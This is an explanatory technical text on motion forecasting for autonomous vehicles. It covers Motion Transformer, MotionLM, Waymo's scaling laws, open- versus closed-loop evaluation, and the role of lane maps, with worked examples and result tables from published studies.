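Suppose the network predicting the car that is braking towards the junction has only three intention points. A driver who approached the same way turned right and, after eight seconds, was 20 metres ahead and 30 metres to the right.

| Intention point | Position (ahead, right) | Distance from the recorded end | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | (75, 0) | 62.6 m | 60% |
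| Left turn | (28, −40) | 70.5 m | 10% |
| Right turn | (20, 35) | 5.0 m | 30% |

The right-turn point is the closest, so only the right-turn path receives a correction to its positions. Suppose that at the last time step this path's centre is at (21, 33), with widths of 2 metres and no tilt. It is 1 metre off in one direction and 3 metres off in the other, so

L = log 2 + log 2 + ½·[(1/2)² + (3/2)²] − log 0.3 = 1.39 + 1.25 + 1.20 = 3.84

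Training then moves the centre towards (20, 30), narrows the width ahead and increases the width to the right. With widths of 1 and 3 metres, the position part of the loss would fall from 2.64 to 2.10. Training also raises the probability of the right turn and lowers the other two. The straight and left paths stay where they are, because this recording doesn't show where a car going straight or left would have been.

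Over thousands of examples in which drivers approach a junction in a similar way, the predicted probabilities settle near the share of drivers who took each exit. If 60% went straight, 10% turned left and 30% turned right, predicting those probabilities gives the lowest average loss.

If another driver makes a U-turn and ends up 20 metres behind the starting position and 10 metres to the left, the closest intention point is the left turn, 57 metres away. Training therefore pulls the left-turn path towards the U-turn. Left turns are far more common and pull it back, so the network never learns a separate path for U-turns. With 64 points the gaps are much smaller, but the points are still averages of where most drivers ended up. A driver who reverses out of a junction, or crosses into the oncoming lane to get around a lorry, may end up far from any point.

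### From 64 paths to six

Motion Transformer predicts 64 paths for each road user, which is more than a planner can use, and Waymo's test allows only six. To choose the six, it takes the most probable path, removes every other path that ends within 2.5 metres of it, and repeats this with the remaining paths until it has six. This procedure is called non-maximum suppression.

Ranking paths by their individual probabilities works badly when the network splits one manoeuvre among many paths. Suppose the network gives eight right-turn paths 5% each and two straight paths 15% each. The right turn is more likely overall, at 40% against 30%, but the two straight paths rank first. Wu and colleagues found that training only the path closest to the one actually taken encourages this splitting, because it divides the possible futures into regions as k-means does.

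Wu and colleagues tried combining neighbouring paths into weighted averages instead of choosing among them. On Waymo's dataset, merging the 64 paths of an MTR-e2e model into five gave a minFDE of 3.5 metres, compared with 5.9 metres when non-maximum suppression picked the five. The miss rate rose slightly, from 59% to 60%, so merging mostly made bad misses smaller. Both errors are far larger than those Shi and colleagues report for the standard model. MTR-e2e chooses by predicted path, which makes it harder to train with many paths, so the gain would probably be smaller with fixed intention points.

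### Scores, and what each part adds

On Waymo's test for single road users, Motion Transformer had a mAP of 0.413 and a miss rate of 13.5%. Among earlier models that did not combine several networks, the best mAP was 0.328 and the best miss rate was 15.6%. Combining seven versions of Motion Transformer with its six-path variant raised the mAP to 0.449. Cyclists were the hardest to predict, with a miss rate of 17.9%, compared with 15.1% for vehicles and 7.5% for pedestrians.

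To see what each part contributed, Shi and colleagues trained reduced versions on a fifth of the training data:

| Version | Miss rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Six learned queries, no intention points | 21.3% | 0.263 |
| 64 intention points | 18.5% | 0.306 |
| Also refining the path over six layers | 17.8% | 0.317 |
| Also collecting map pieces along each path | 17.6% | 0.323 |
| Also forecasting the other road users | 16.7% | 0.344 |

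Of the design changes in the table, the intention points made the largest difference. Forecasting the other road users made the second largest, which fits with Waymo choosing clips in which road users interact. Training the complete model on all the data instead of a fifth raised its mAP on the same validation scenes from 0.344 to 0.416, almost as large an improvement as all the design changes together.

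Shi and colleagues also trained the model on *Argoverse 2*. Its miss rate was 15%, lower than that of any of the ten leading entries at the time, but two entries clearly beat it on Brier-minFDE. When only the most confident path counted, its miss rate was 58%, and the other entries had higher ones.

The model also has to encode the entire scene again for each road user, because it measures all positions relative to the one it is predicting. *LAMP* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports about 34 milliseconds per prediction on one graphics processor. Predicting eight road users one after another would take about 0.27 seconds, nearly three times the interval between updates of the tracking histories. Processing them in parallel takes less time, but the amount of computation still grows with the number of road users.

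### Keeping the paths on lanes

The intention points are the same at every junction, so some fall on buildings or in lanes that a car cannot reach, and the network has to learn from the map to give those a low probability. *ControlMTR* (2024) replaces the fixed points with ones that fit the scene. It follows the lane links from the road user's lane to find every lane the road user can legally reach, and spaces the points evenly along those lanes. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) also generates points for each scene, and uses them either alone or mixed with the fixed ones. Its predictions improved even for pedestrians and cyclists, for whom it kept the fixed points.

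Han and colleagues kept the same set of options for every scene but made each one a complete path instead of an endpoint. A separate network learns 64 typical path shapes from recorded driving, so a quick turn and a slow one that end in the same place can be different options. For each scene, a selector keeps 16 of the 64. In training, the selector's target weight for each shape is proportional to exp(−d), where d is the distance in metres from the end of the shape to the nearest reachable lane. A shape that ends 3 metres away gets 5% of the weight of one that ends on a reachable lane.

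They compared LAMP with Motion Transformer on *Argoverse 2*:

| | Motion Transformer | LAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Paths that stay on the drivable area | 92.5% | 94.2% |
| Paths that also obey lane links and rules | 66.5% | 77.4% |
| Average distance between the ends of the six paths | 11.0 m | 16.2 m |
| minFDE | 1.67 m | 1.79 m |

Almost all of Motion Transformer's paths stayed on the road, but a third broke a lane rule, so the original network was much more reliable about where the road was than about which lanes connect. LAMP's paths were more varied and more often legal, but the best of them ended 7% further from the road user's actual position. Using the map to shape the paths as well as to select them raised the legal share to 79.4%. The average distance between endpoints fell to 10.4 metres, because most of the paths followed the main lane.

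*Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (Chao, Haß and colleagues, 2026) left the network's design unchanged and added training penalties for predicted collisions and for predicted positions far from a lane centre. On recordings from one junction in Munich, these penalties reduced the average distance to the nearest lane centre from 6.1 to 4.7 metres over five seconds. The text also reports better accuracy, but the table for two seconds shows the average error rising from 0.55 to 0.94 metres, so the effect on accuracy is unclear.

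Han and colleagues argue that legal paths are the useful ones, since planners usually discard predictions that break traffic rules. Liang and colleagues warned in 2020 that older systems generating paths only from the map could not predict rare, rule-breaking moves that may matter for safety. A predicted left turn from a straight-only lane would count as a feasibility error in LAMP's measure, even though a self-driving car needs to predict drivers who do this. Such a filter improves the average prediction but could remove one that would have prevented a crash. None of these studies reports separate results for drivers who broke the rules.

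Motion Transformer fills gaps in a tracking history with zeros. Waymo's recordings usually provide a full second of history, but a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van may have been visible for only two or three samples. *TaPD* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most predictors get much worse with such short histories. Its system estimates the missing part of the track from the scene, then predicts from the completed track. It also trains the network to produce similar internal numbers for a short history and a slightly longer one. The method improved predictions most for the shortest histories, but the estimated part of the track can be wrong, and the predictor would then treat it as if the car had observed it.

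### Two cars predicted separately

Predicting one road user at a time causes trouble when two of them have to agree on who goes first. Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. In half of the recordings, the oncoming driver slows down and the turning car goes. In the other half, the oncoming car keeps going and the turning car waits. Separate predictions get both cars right, with 50% for each choice, but give the wrong answer for the pair:

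| Turning car | Oncoming car | Recorded | From separate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | Slows | 50% | 25% |
| Waits | Keeps going | 50% | 25% |
| Goes | Keeps going | 0% | 25% |
| Waits | Slows | 0% | 25% |

Half of the probability is on outcomes that never happened, including a collision. A self-driving car behind the turning car might brake unnecessarily because of that false prediction.

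Shi and colleagues used this method for Waymo's interactive test. They took six paths for each of the two road users, multiplied the probabilities for all 36 combinations and kept the six most likely. This gave the best result at the time, a mAP of 0.204, but it missed 44% of pairs. If a model missed each road user 13.5% of the time and the misses were independent, it would miss only 25% of pairs. The higher miss rate comes partly from the harder scenes in the interactive test and partly from keeping only six combinations, some of which may pair conflicting paths. The encoder's rough forecasts help a little by giving each prediction some information about the other road user's future. But they contain only one future per road user, so they can't represent one road user waiting if the other goes.

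With eight road users, six paths each would give 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, combinations.

*MTR++* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) changed the design to predict several road users at once and pass information between their intention queries. According to the project's code page, *Motion Transformer (MTR)*, this version won the 2023 Waymo challenge. Parallel ModeSeq, the 2025 winner for pairs, drops the intention points. It also needs no combining step, because each of its six outputs already contains a path for both road users. Zhou and colleagues generate the outputs in order, which also let them change the training rule. Training rewards the earliest output that matches the recording, instead of the closest one, and pushes later outputs away from futures that earlier ones already cover. On interacting pairs, Parallel ModeSeq's miss rate was about six percentage points below Motion Transformer's.

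## MotionLM and Waymo's scaling study

Predicting each road user separately goes wrong at a left turn because each prediction fixes a whole eight-second path, while drivers adjust to each other several times in that time. A predictor can imitate these adjustments by moving everyone forward one short step at a time, with each step depending on what everyone did before. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), a Waymo paper, does this with the method behind language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word from the text before it.

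### Motion as tokens

MotionLM divides the next eight seconds into 16 steps of half a second. At each step, it chooses a token for each road user from a fixed list of 169 small movements, as a language model chooses from a fixed list of word pieces. (In Motion Transformer, a token is a list of numbers that describes an object.)

Each token encodes the change in a road user's movement from one half-second step to the next. Seff and colleagues divided movements of −18 to +18 metres per step into 128 bins, each about 0.28 metres wide. A token combines one of 13 changes in forward distance with one of 13 changes in sideways distance, which gives 169 possible tokens. If a car brakes at 2 m/s², each step is 0.5 metres shorter than the one before, so the nearest token reduces the forward distance by two bins. If the 13 options run from six bins less to six bins more, the hardest braking they can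 express is about 6.8 m/s², close to the 7 m/s² used earlier for hard braking.

An encoder first condenses the map, the traffic lights and the tracking histories, much as Motion Transformer's does. The second half of the network then calculates a probability for each of the 169 tokens, for every road user at every step. Write S for the scene, aₙ(t) for the token of road user n at step t, and A(t) for the tokens of all road users at that step. The probability of a whole joint future is

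P(A(1), …, A(T) | S) = Πₜ Πₙ p(aₙ(t) | A(1), …, A(t−1), S)

Each road user's token depends on what all road users did in earlier steps, but not on what the others do in the same step. Seff and colleagues justify this with human reaction times, since a driver generally needs at least half a second to lift their foot off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes.

Training raises the probability of the tokens that match the recording. MotionLM needs no intention points, because repeated random draws from the token probabilities produce different futures. During training, the model predicts each token from earlier tokens in the recording, but in use it predicts from its own earlier draws, so a mistake in the first second can grow over the next seven seconds.

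### A left turn in half-second steps

Take the car waiting to turn left and the oncoming car, and suppose each has only two tokens, "go" and "hold back". In the first half second, neither has any information about the other's choice. If each goes half the time, all four combinations have a probability of 25%, just as with separate predictions. The difference appears at the next step. With made-up but plausible probabilities:

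| First half second | Turning car goes next | Oncoming car goes next | Both go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the turning car goes | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Only the oncoming car goes | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Both go | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Both hold back | 70% | 20% | 14% |

The chance that both cars go in each of the first two steps is 25% × 18%, or 4.5%. If the same probabilities apply again, the chance falls to 0.8% after three steps. By then the turning car, pulling away at 2 m/s², has moved only 2.25 metres, so nearly all of these conflicts end before it reaches the oncoming lane. Separate predictions would leave the probability of a collision at 25%.

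In one recorded scene, a car was turning across a cyclist's path. In MotionLM's most probable joint prediction, the car yields to the cyclist, and in the next most probable, it turns before the cyclist arrives.

### From samples to six joint paths

One run through the 16 steps gives one possible future. For Waymo's interactive test, Seff and colleagues drew 512 futures from each of eight separately trained copies of the model, then grouped them into six. They started the groups from well-separated futures and refined them with k-means. A future belongs to a group only if both road users' paths are close to the group's. Each group's probability is its share of the futures, so if the turning car waits in 300 of 512 futures, waiting has a probability of about 59%.

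At each step they sampled only from the most likely tokens, those that together make up 95% of the probability. This improved the samples but also ruled out the least likely moves, which may include a sudden swerve.

MotionLM had the best mAP on the interactive test at the time, 0.218 compared with 0.204 for Motion Transformer, and missed 41% of pairs instead of 44%. Its predicted road users overlapped in 2.9% of development scenes, compared with 4.0% for a version that did not share information between road users after the start of the prediction. Joint prediction therefore removed about a quarter of the overlaps. Most of the remaining ones are probably errors, since recorded road users hardly ever collide.

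The gain in accuracy was smaller. For a single copy of the model, exchanging information at every step cut the miss rate from 51.1% to 49.4%, while combining eight copies cut it to 40.9%. A car would hardly have time to draw so many samples, because one copy took 138 milliseconds to draw 256 futures for two road users, longer than the 100 milliseconds between tracking updates.

### Predictions that depend on the car's plan

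Other road users also react to the self-driving car. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Structured Reactive Planning*, point out that another vehicle at a junction will yield if the self-driving car goes first, and otherwise will go first itself. A system that finishes predicting before it starts planning has to commit to one of these outcomes too early.

Conditional prediction avoids this by fixing the car's own path for each candidate plan in turn and predicting what everyone else will do given that path. In an example from *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), when the plan was to stop, the network predicted that the other car would pass first and the car behind would stay still. When the plan was to drive through, it predicted that the other car would yield and the car behind would start moving.

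MotionLM makes such predictions by fixing one road user to a chosen path and sampling tokens only for the others. In one scene, it predicted that a pedestrian would most likely cross the road. When Seff and colleagues fixed a turning car to the path it really took, MotionLM predicted that the pedestrian would most likely wait.

Suppose a self-driving car has stopped behind another car. In recordings, the car behind moves off because the car in front has already done so, and the two movements nearly always occur together. A model that receives the whole plan "move forward" at once can use this correlation backwards and predict that the car in front will move too. The planner would then treat driving into an occupied space as safe, and the car would hit the one in front. MotionLM's predictions for the car in front depend only on steps that have already happened, so they can't be based on the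 self-driving car's future movement.

To measure the difference, Seff and colleagues modified the model so that it received the fixed road user's entire future. The soft mAP was 0.395 without conditioning, 0.410 with step-by-step conditioning and 0.427 with the entire future. The last version scored best because it could reason backwards from a following car's movements to what the leading car did. That inference is valid in a recording, so it raises the score on an open-loop test, but a planner that relied on it could cause a crash.

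Seff and colleagues don't claim that the step-by-step version captures cause and effect. Suppose drivers in the recordings often pull out after an oncoming driver waves them through. The data don't include the waves, so a model could learn that pulling out makes oncoming drivers yield. A planner using that model might then pull out in front of someone who hadn't waved. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because they would also lack the waves.

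### The freezing robot problem

A planner that ignores other people's reactions makes the opposite mistake. Trautman and Krause (2010) described the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. In complex enough surroundings, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, although a safe path usually exists.

Growing uncertainty is part of the cause. In a simple model where people keep a constant velocity apart from small random accelerations, the spread of their likely positions is about eight times as wide after four seconds as after one. In a crowd, these spreads soon cover the whole floor. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that even perfect predictions of individuals are not enough. When people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, the paths they would take if the robot were not there leave no gap.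 People get through such crowds because others make room for them, so the predictions have to include that too.

Trautman tested this with a robot over 488 runs in a university dining hall at lunchtime. At densities near one person per square metre, a planner that modelled people making room did about as well as humans steering the robot remotely. A planner without such a model behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot whose planner assumed no cooperation took a wide detour around people and hit a wall, so excessive caution can be dangerous too. Drivers, though, may be less willing to make room than students in a dining hall.

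*Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving* (2024) gives the example of a car leaving a crowded car park after a football game. If the planner is very uncertain about what everyone nearby will do, the only perfectly safe choice is to do nothing, whereas a human driver edges out until someone lets them in.

The penalties from the earlier left-turn example show why edging out works. Waiting for the next gap costs 1 and a collision costs 1,000. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the oncoming driver will yield once the car starts to move. Edging forward without entering the oncoming lane costs 0.2 for the inconvenience. If the oncoming driver then visibly slows, a collision risk of 1 in 2,000 remains, which costs 0.5. The expected penalties are:

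go regardless: 0.3 × 1,000 = 300

wait: 1

edge forward, then decide: 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.85

Edging forward is slightly better than waiting and much better than going regardless. *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) uses the same manoeuvre to explain contingency planning, in which a plan has branches that depend on what others do. A planner needs conditional predictions for this, because it has to compare how the oncoming driver would respond to each move. It also has to be able to change its plan. If it relied on the 70%, it would drive too aggressively instead of getting stuck.

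In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a planner that took reactions into account completed merges and turns faster than one that did not, and its collision rate was no worse. The main obstacle is computation. If the car can choose among three actions every half second, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, plans over four seconds, and each needs separate predictions for everyone else. *Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving* reduces the computation by planning over a limited set of distinct behaviours. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) fixes the car's path and simulates the other vehicles' responses step by step, so that a planner could revise the path along the way.

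### Waymo's scaling study

Making MotionLM larger did not help on the public dataset. A version with 27 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) missed 61% of interacting pairs, compared with 50% for one with 9 million, because it fitted the training examples too closely. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment at Waymo with 447,000 hours of driving, nearly 800 times as much as in the public dataset. Waymo's safety drivers drove all of those hours manually.

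Waymo's researchers trained 84 MotionLM-type models with between 0.9 and 118 million parameters. Each model received five seconds of history and predicted the next 11 seconds for eight road users together. The researchers used seven levels of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training), and the highest was more than a hundred times the lowest. At each level, larger models trained on fewer examples, so the researchers could find the best balance between model size and data.

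For the best model at each compute budget C, the training loss followed

L(C) = a·C^b + L₀

where b is negative and L₀ is a floor that more compute does not remove. Every increase in compute helped, but by less and less. The floor may reflect how unpredictable people are, in which case no model could go below it. Baniodeh and colleagues think it more likely comes from the limited data, from training examples that overlap in time, and from the basic description of the scene that the models received. The loss fell for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists alike. It was lower for the recording car's own path than for other vehicles, since the sensors never lose sight of their own car.

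The best number of parameters N and the best number of training examples D grew with compute as

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

The ratio of the exponents is 1.43, which Baniodeh and colleagues round to 1.5 in their main result, that model size should grow 1.5 times as fast as the data. This is a ratio of growth rates, so with ten times the compute, the model should be 4.3 times as large and train on 2.8 times as many examples. If the data doubles, the model should be about 2.7 times as large.

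The best models were still about 50 times smaller than the best language models for the same compute. This may be because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many hours of it to learn the rare manoeuvres, or because driving depends more on reasoning about space than on stored knowledge. Small models are useful in a car, which has to run them several times a second on its own computer.

A model can also use more compute after training, by sampling more possible futures before grouping them into six. Baniodeh and colleagues varied the number of samples from 8 to 1,024 for three sizes of model. More samples reduced the distance errors and raised the mAP, and a small model with many samples could match a larger one with few. Beyond a certain point, extra samples added little, and running the larger model took less compute.

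Waymo also trained models only on other road users' movements, then tested them on predicting the recording car's path. This worked reasonably well, with ten miles of observing others as useful as two to three miles of the car's own recorded driving. A company entering a new city could therefore learn something about driving there by watching traffic. Waymo's own cars and sensors collected all the data, though, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

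### The closed-loop test

Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether larger models also drive better. They gave each model a route and briefly trained it further to plan the self-driving car's path. Each model then drove through 30-second simulated scenes. Some of the other road users replayed recorded movements, while models trained to imitate people controlled the rest and could react.

Every tenth of a second, the planning model sampled 128 possible paths for the car. It chose the one closest on average to all the others, with a bonus for making progress, and followed the start of it. If 80 of the paths wait and 48 go, this method usually selects a path that waits, rather than a useless average of waiting and going. The team adjusted the bonus for each model so that they were all about equally assertive, since an overly cautious model might otherwise avoid collisions by not moving.

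A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much farther or much less far than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose, along a curve similar to the loss curve. Baniodeh and colleagues concluded that open-loop results can be a good proxy for closed-loop driving. But two of the three kinds of failure measure differences from a human driver rather than danger, so a lower count doesn't necessarily mean fewer collisions.

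### Lower error and better driving

By contrast, an earlier study by Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, found no significant relationship between a predictor's average displacement error and how well the car drove. They connected eight predictors to two planners and tested them in crowded simulated streets. They scored the driving by how often the car came within a metre of others, how fast it travelled and how smoothly it drove, and measured each predictor's error on scenes recorded in the same simulator.

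Tran and colleagues found that the mismatch between prediction errors on recordings and driving performance arose mainly because each predictor makes the car drive differently, which changes how other road users respond and therefore what there is to predict. A recording contains only the responses to the car that made it. When they measured the errors during the simulated drives instead, the correlation with driving performance was much stronger. They calculated that this effect explained 77.0% of the mismatch with the simpler planner and 70.3% with the more elaborate one.

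The predictor's speed also mattered, because a slow predictor leaves a planner less time to compare its options. These are driving scores for the more elaborate planner, where higher is better:

| Predictor | Time per prediction | Score in real time | Score with the simulator slowed 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
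| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |

The constant-velocity predictor did best when planning in real time, although it has no information about lanes or other road users. Even with 30 times as long to plan, the car drove slightly better with constant velocity than with LaneGCN. The test covers only eight predictors in one simulator, and this planner evaluates many possible futures, which may make up for a crude predictor.

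The two results conflict less than they seem to. Tran and colleagues compared designs that differed in speed, type of output and method. Baniodeh and colleagues kept one design and changed only its size, data and compute. Their model also produced the car's path itself, so the results did not depend on how well a separate planner used its predictions. Lower error from scaling up one model appears to go with better driving, but lower error than a rival design is weak evidence of it. Baniodeh and colleagues give much the same explanation for why earlier comparisons disagreed with theirs. They also claim more broadly that open-loop results are a good proxy for driving performance, but a single family of models is too little evidence for that.

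Later evidence fits this reading. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for systems that plan the car's own path. The rank correlation between error and driving score would be −1 if the systems with the lowest errors always drove best, and 0 if there were no relationship. Across seven systems it was −0.36, which could easily be chance. One system was off by 0.73 metres and scored 38 out of 100 for driving, while another was off by 0.92 metres and scored 66.

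A different open-loop score worked much better. It checks a planned path for collisions, leaving the road, near misses, discomfort and lack of progress. Its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.90 across eight systems, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Progress alone reached 0.83. Collisions alone reached only 0.45, partly because all the systems avoided nearly all collisions in the open-loop test. The system with the best safety scores came only fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few systems and the results came from different papers.

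*Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes a score for predictors that gives more weight to either accuracy or the variety of predicted paths, depending on how critical the scene is. This score matched driving performance better than the usual error measures did. The leaderboards for Waymo's dataset and *Argoverse 2* still rank different designs by how well they match recordings, a comparison that gives the least information about driving performance.

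### Shared models and simulated traffic

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company has since replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, partly to benefit from the kind of scaling that has improved language models. The largest models are too slow to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to copy them, a method called distillation.

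A single Waymo model both predicts what other road users will do and proposes the car's path, so training can use errors in that path to adjust the whole network, including the earlier parts that interpret sensor data. However, the cause of a mistake is harder to find, because the path the model predicts for a pedestrian may not have determined the car's action.

Some competitors go further and use a single network to turn sensor data into driving. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo guards against this with a separate onboard layer that checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo has a commercial interest in the argument, since a simpler route to driverless cars would reduce the value of its 15-year head start.

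Closed-loop testing needs simulated road users who react to the car. Waymo (2026) describes a newer simulator, the Waymo World Model, which generates camera and lidar data. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D scenes. Engineers can change the road layout or the behaviour of other road users, or replay a real drive with a different decision, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone instead of yielding. Waymo also trains its driving models in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives rewards or penalties.

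The simulated road users are themselves predictions, so such a test is only as good as its model of how people react. At Waymo, the same underlying model supports the driver, the simulator and the "critic" that grades the driving. If that model overestimates how often drivers yield, the car may pull out too readily while the simulated drivers brake for it, and the test would not reveal the mistake. The mistake can show up on real trips, which Waymo searches for poor driving using the critic.

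Another company, Waabi, tests its simulator by comparing how its vehicle drives in simulation and in reality. It reports a realism score of 99.7% in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). The score measures how Waabi's own vehicle behaves, so it is only an indirect check on whether the simulated pedestrians and drivers react as real ones would.

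## Lane maps, and prediction without them

Motion Transformer and MotionLM both take a lane map as input and are scored on the assumption that it is correct. On the road, someone has to survey the streets and keep the map current, and the car has to locate itself on it to within centimetres. A car that did not need the map could drive on streets that nobody has surveyed, but its predictions would be worse, and researchers have measured by how much.

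### Making the map

Waymo maps an area before its cars operate there. According to Let's Talk Self-Driving's *Learn More*, a public information page, Waymo's mapping team records the roads in 3D with sensors on test vehicles, then adds details such as the lengths of crossings and the positions of traffic lights and signs. Waymo says it also maps lane markers, kerbs and stop signs.

Each lidar scan measures distances from the car's position at the time, so software has to work out that position for every scan before joining them. A common method starts with a rough position from satellite signals and wheel speeds, then shifts and turns each scan until fixed objects, such as walls and poles, line up with the same objects in neighbouring scans. Small errors add up along a street, so the software also matches scans from different drives and adjusts all the positions together to minimise the total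 mismatch. It can remove parked cars because they are rarely in the same place on the next drive.

This produces an accurate model of the street's surfaces, but without traffic rules. People and software then trace the lanes, link each lane to the lanes a driver may enter from it, and connect each signal to the lanes it controls. Some additions mark things that aren't visible on the street. For example, Waymo's maps of car parks include "implied stops", where the car should stop even though there is no sign, according to Verger in *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos*.

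### Finding the car on the map

Satellite signals bounce off buildings, and the resulting position error can exceed 3 metres, nearly the width of a lane, according to *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (Wan, Keen and Vinel, 2026). A car with a lane map therefore uses the satellite position only as a first guess. It shifts that guess until its current lidar scan fits the surfaces stored in the map, which reduces the error to centimetres.

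The predictor needs this accuracy because the car measures everyone else's position relative to itself. A road user's position on the map is

q = c + R(θ)·m

where c is the car's own position, θ its heading, m the measured position of the road user relative to the car, and R(θ) a rotation by the heading. An error of 3 metres in c moves every road user 3 metres relative to the lanes. An error of one degree in θ moves an oncoming car 60 metres away by 60 × tan 1°, or about 1 metre. Either error can put a car that is going straight on into the turning lane on the map, and the predictor would then expect it to turn.

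### What the map gives a predictor

A lane map narrows down where a vehicle is likely to go. If a car is in a lane that only turns right, a right turn is by far its most likely move, even before it slows down or signals. The map also shows where pedestrians usually cross and where drivers have to stop. A network that takes these features as input doesn't have to infer them from movement alone.

In one example from *OSM vs HD Maps* (Liao, Doshi and colleagues, 2023), a car stood towards the left of the road at a junction. With a lane map, the paper's predictor forecast a turn, which the researchers attribute to the lane information. With OpenStreetMap, a free map made by volunteers that shows how roads connect but not where the lanes are, it missed the turn because the map data did not mark the place as a junction.

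Liao and colleagues found that the lane map gave clearly better predictions than the other map for cars, buses and motorcycles, but that the two differed little for pedestrians and cyclists, who often don't follow lanes.

### Taking the map away

Wan and colleagues argue that good maps made in advance consistently give better predictions than online maps or no map. They cite Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, who replaced the map input of existing predictors on the nuScenes dataset. LaPred takes lanes as polylines, as Motion Transformer does, while AgentFormer takes an overhead picture. The table gives the average error in metres for the best of several paths over six seconds. The two predictors were not scored on the same number of paths, so the figures can be compared only within a column:

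| Map input | LaPred | AgentFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct lane map | 1.24 | 1.85 |
| Online map, predictor retrained on it | 1.67 | 1.86 |
| No map, predictor retrained without one | 1.65 | 1.97 |
| Online map, no retraining | 2.27 | 3.13 |
| No map, no retraining | 2.39 | 2.75 |

LaPred's error was about 0.4 metres higher without the correct map, and an online map was no better than none. AgentFormer's error on this measure barely rose when it used an online map instead of the correct one, so "consistently" is too strong. But AgentFormer also had less to lose, because the correct map reduced its error by only 6% compared with having no map, while it reduced LaPred's by 25%.

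A car cannot retrain its predictor during a drive, so the rows without retraining show what might happen if its map failed. In those rows, LaPred's error nearly doubled. AgentFormer's predictions were worse with a flawed online map than with an empty one, which suggests that the network had learned to rely on any line in its input.

Xu and colleagues also tested two networks that predict directly from camera data, UniAD and ViP3D. UniAD's error was 1.84 metres both with its own online map and after retraining without one, so it was hardly using the map.

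Liao and colleagues compared all three kinds of input on *Argoverse 2*, using a predictor called HiVT that looks at the map within 125 metres of each road user. These are errors for the best of six paths over six seconds:

| Map input | Average error | Final error | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane map | 0.93 m | 1.88 m | 27.7% |
| OpenStreetMap | 1.04 m | 2.24 m | 32.4% |
| No map | 1.66 m | 4.12 m | 47.1% |

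OpenStreetMap, the ordinary map, closed about 84% of the gap between having no map and having a full lane map. The result depended on how much of the map the network could use. With a range of 100 metres, the error was 1.38 metres with OpenStreetMap and 0.94 metres with the lane map. At the longer range, the two maps gave nearly the same error for the first three seconds, and the lane map did better only after that. The tests of online maps described below predict only three seconds ahead, so they may not show this advantage.

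A navigation map also helps a car predict its own path. *SD-RouteFusion* (Voloshyn, Martens and colleagues, 2026) used 480,000 recorded scenarios from ten European countries and the United States. A network with a front camera and the car's recent movement had an average error of 2.19 metres over eight seconds. Adding the route from a navigation map reduced the error to 1.96 metres, and a design that could choose between a path led by the route and one led by the camera reduced it to 1.82. The researchers chose each route using the place where the car actually ended up, as a stand-in for the destination its navigation system would have. These gains don't carry over to other road users, because a self-driving car doesn't know where they are heading.

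### Maps drawn while driving

An online mapper is a network that estimates the nearby lanes from camera images and sometimes lidar. It converts the images into an overhead view, then outputs each line as a chain of points with a label, such as road boundary, lane divider or crossing. Researchers score it out of 100 by the share of lines that fall within a set distance of the true ones, averaged over distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres.

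Gu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*, tested mappers that cover an area 60 metres long and 30 metres wide, centred on the car, so they reach only 30 metres ahead. In the earlier left-turn example, the oncoming car was 72 metres away when the self-driving car had to decide. A predictor using such a map would have no lanes for that car. Xu and colleagues suggest the short range as one reason online maps did so badly in their tests.

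Within that range, errors occur where the cameras can't see well. Gu and colleagues found more uncertainty behind parked cars and at a distance, and more uncertainty about crossings at night. At a bus terminal, one mapper drew a road boundary down the middle of the road, and the predictor then produced paths heading towards pedestrians. *ReSMap* (2026), which adds satellite pictures to the camera images, shows three existing mappers making different mistakes at one junction. One drew crossings that did not exist, another broke the real crossings into fragments, and the third missed the lane dividers on the far side.

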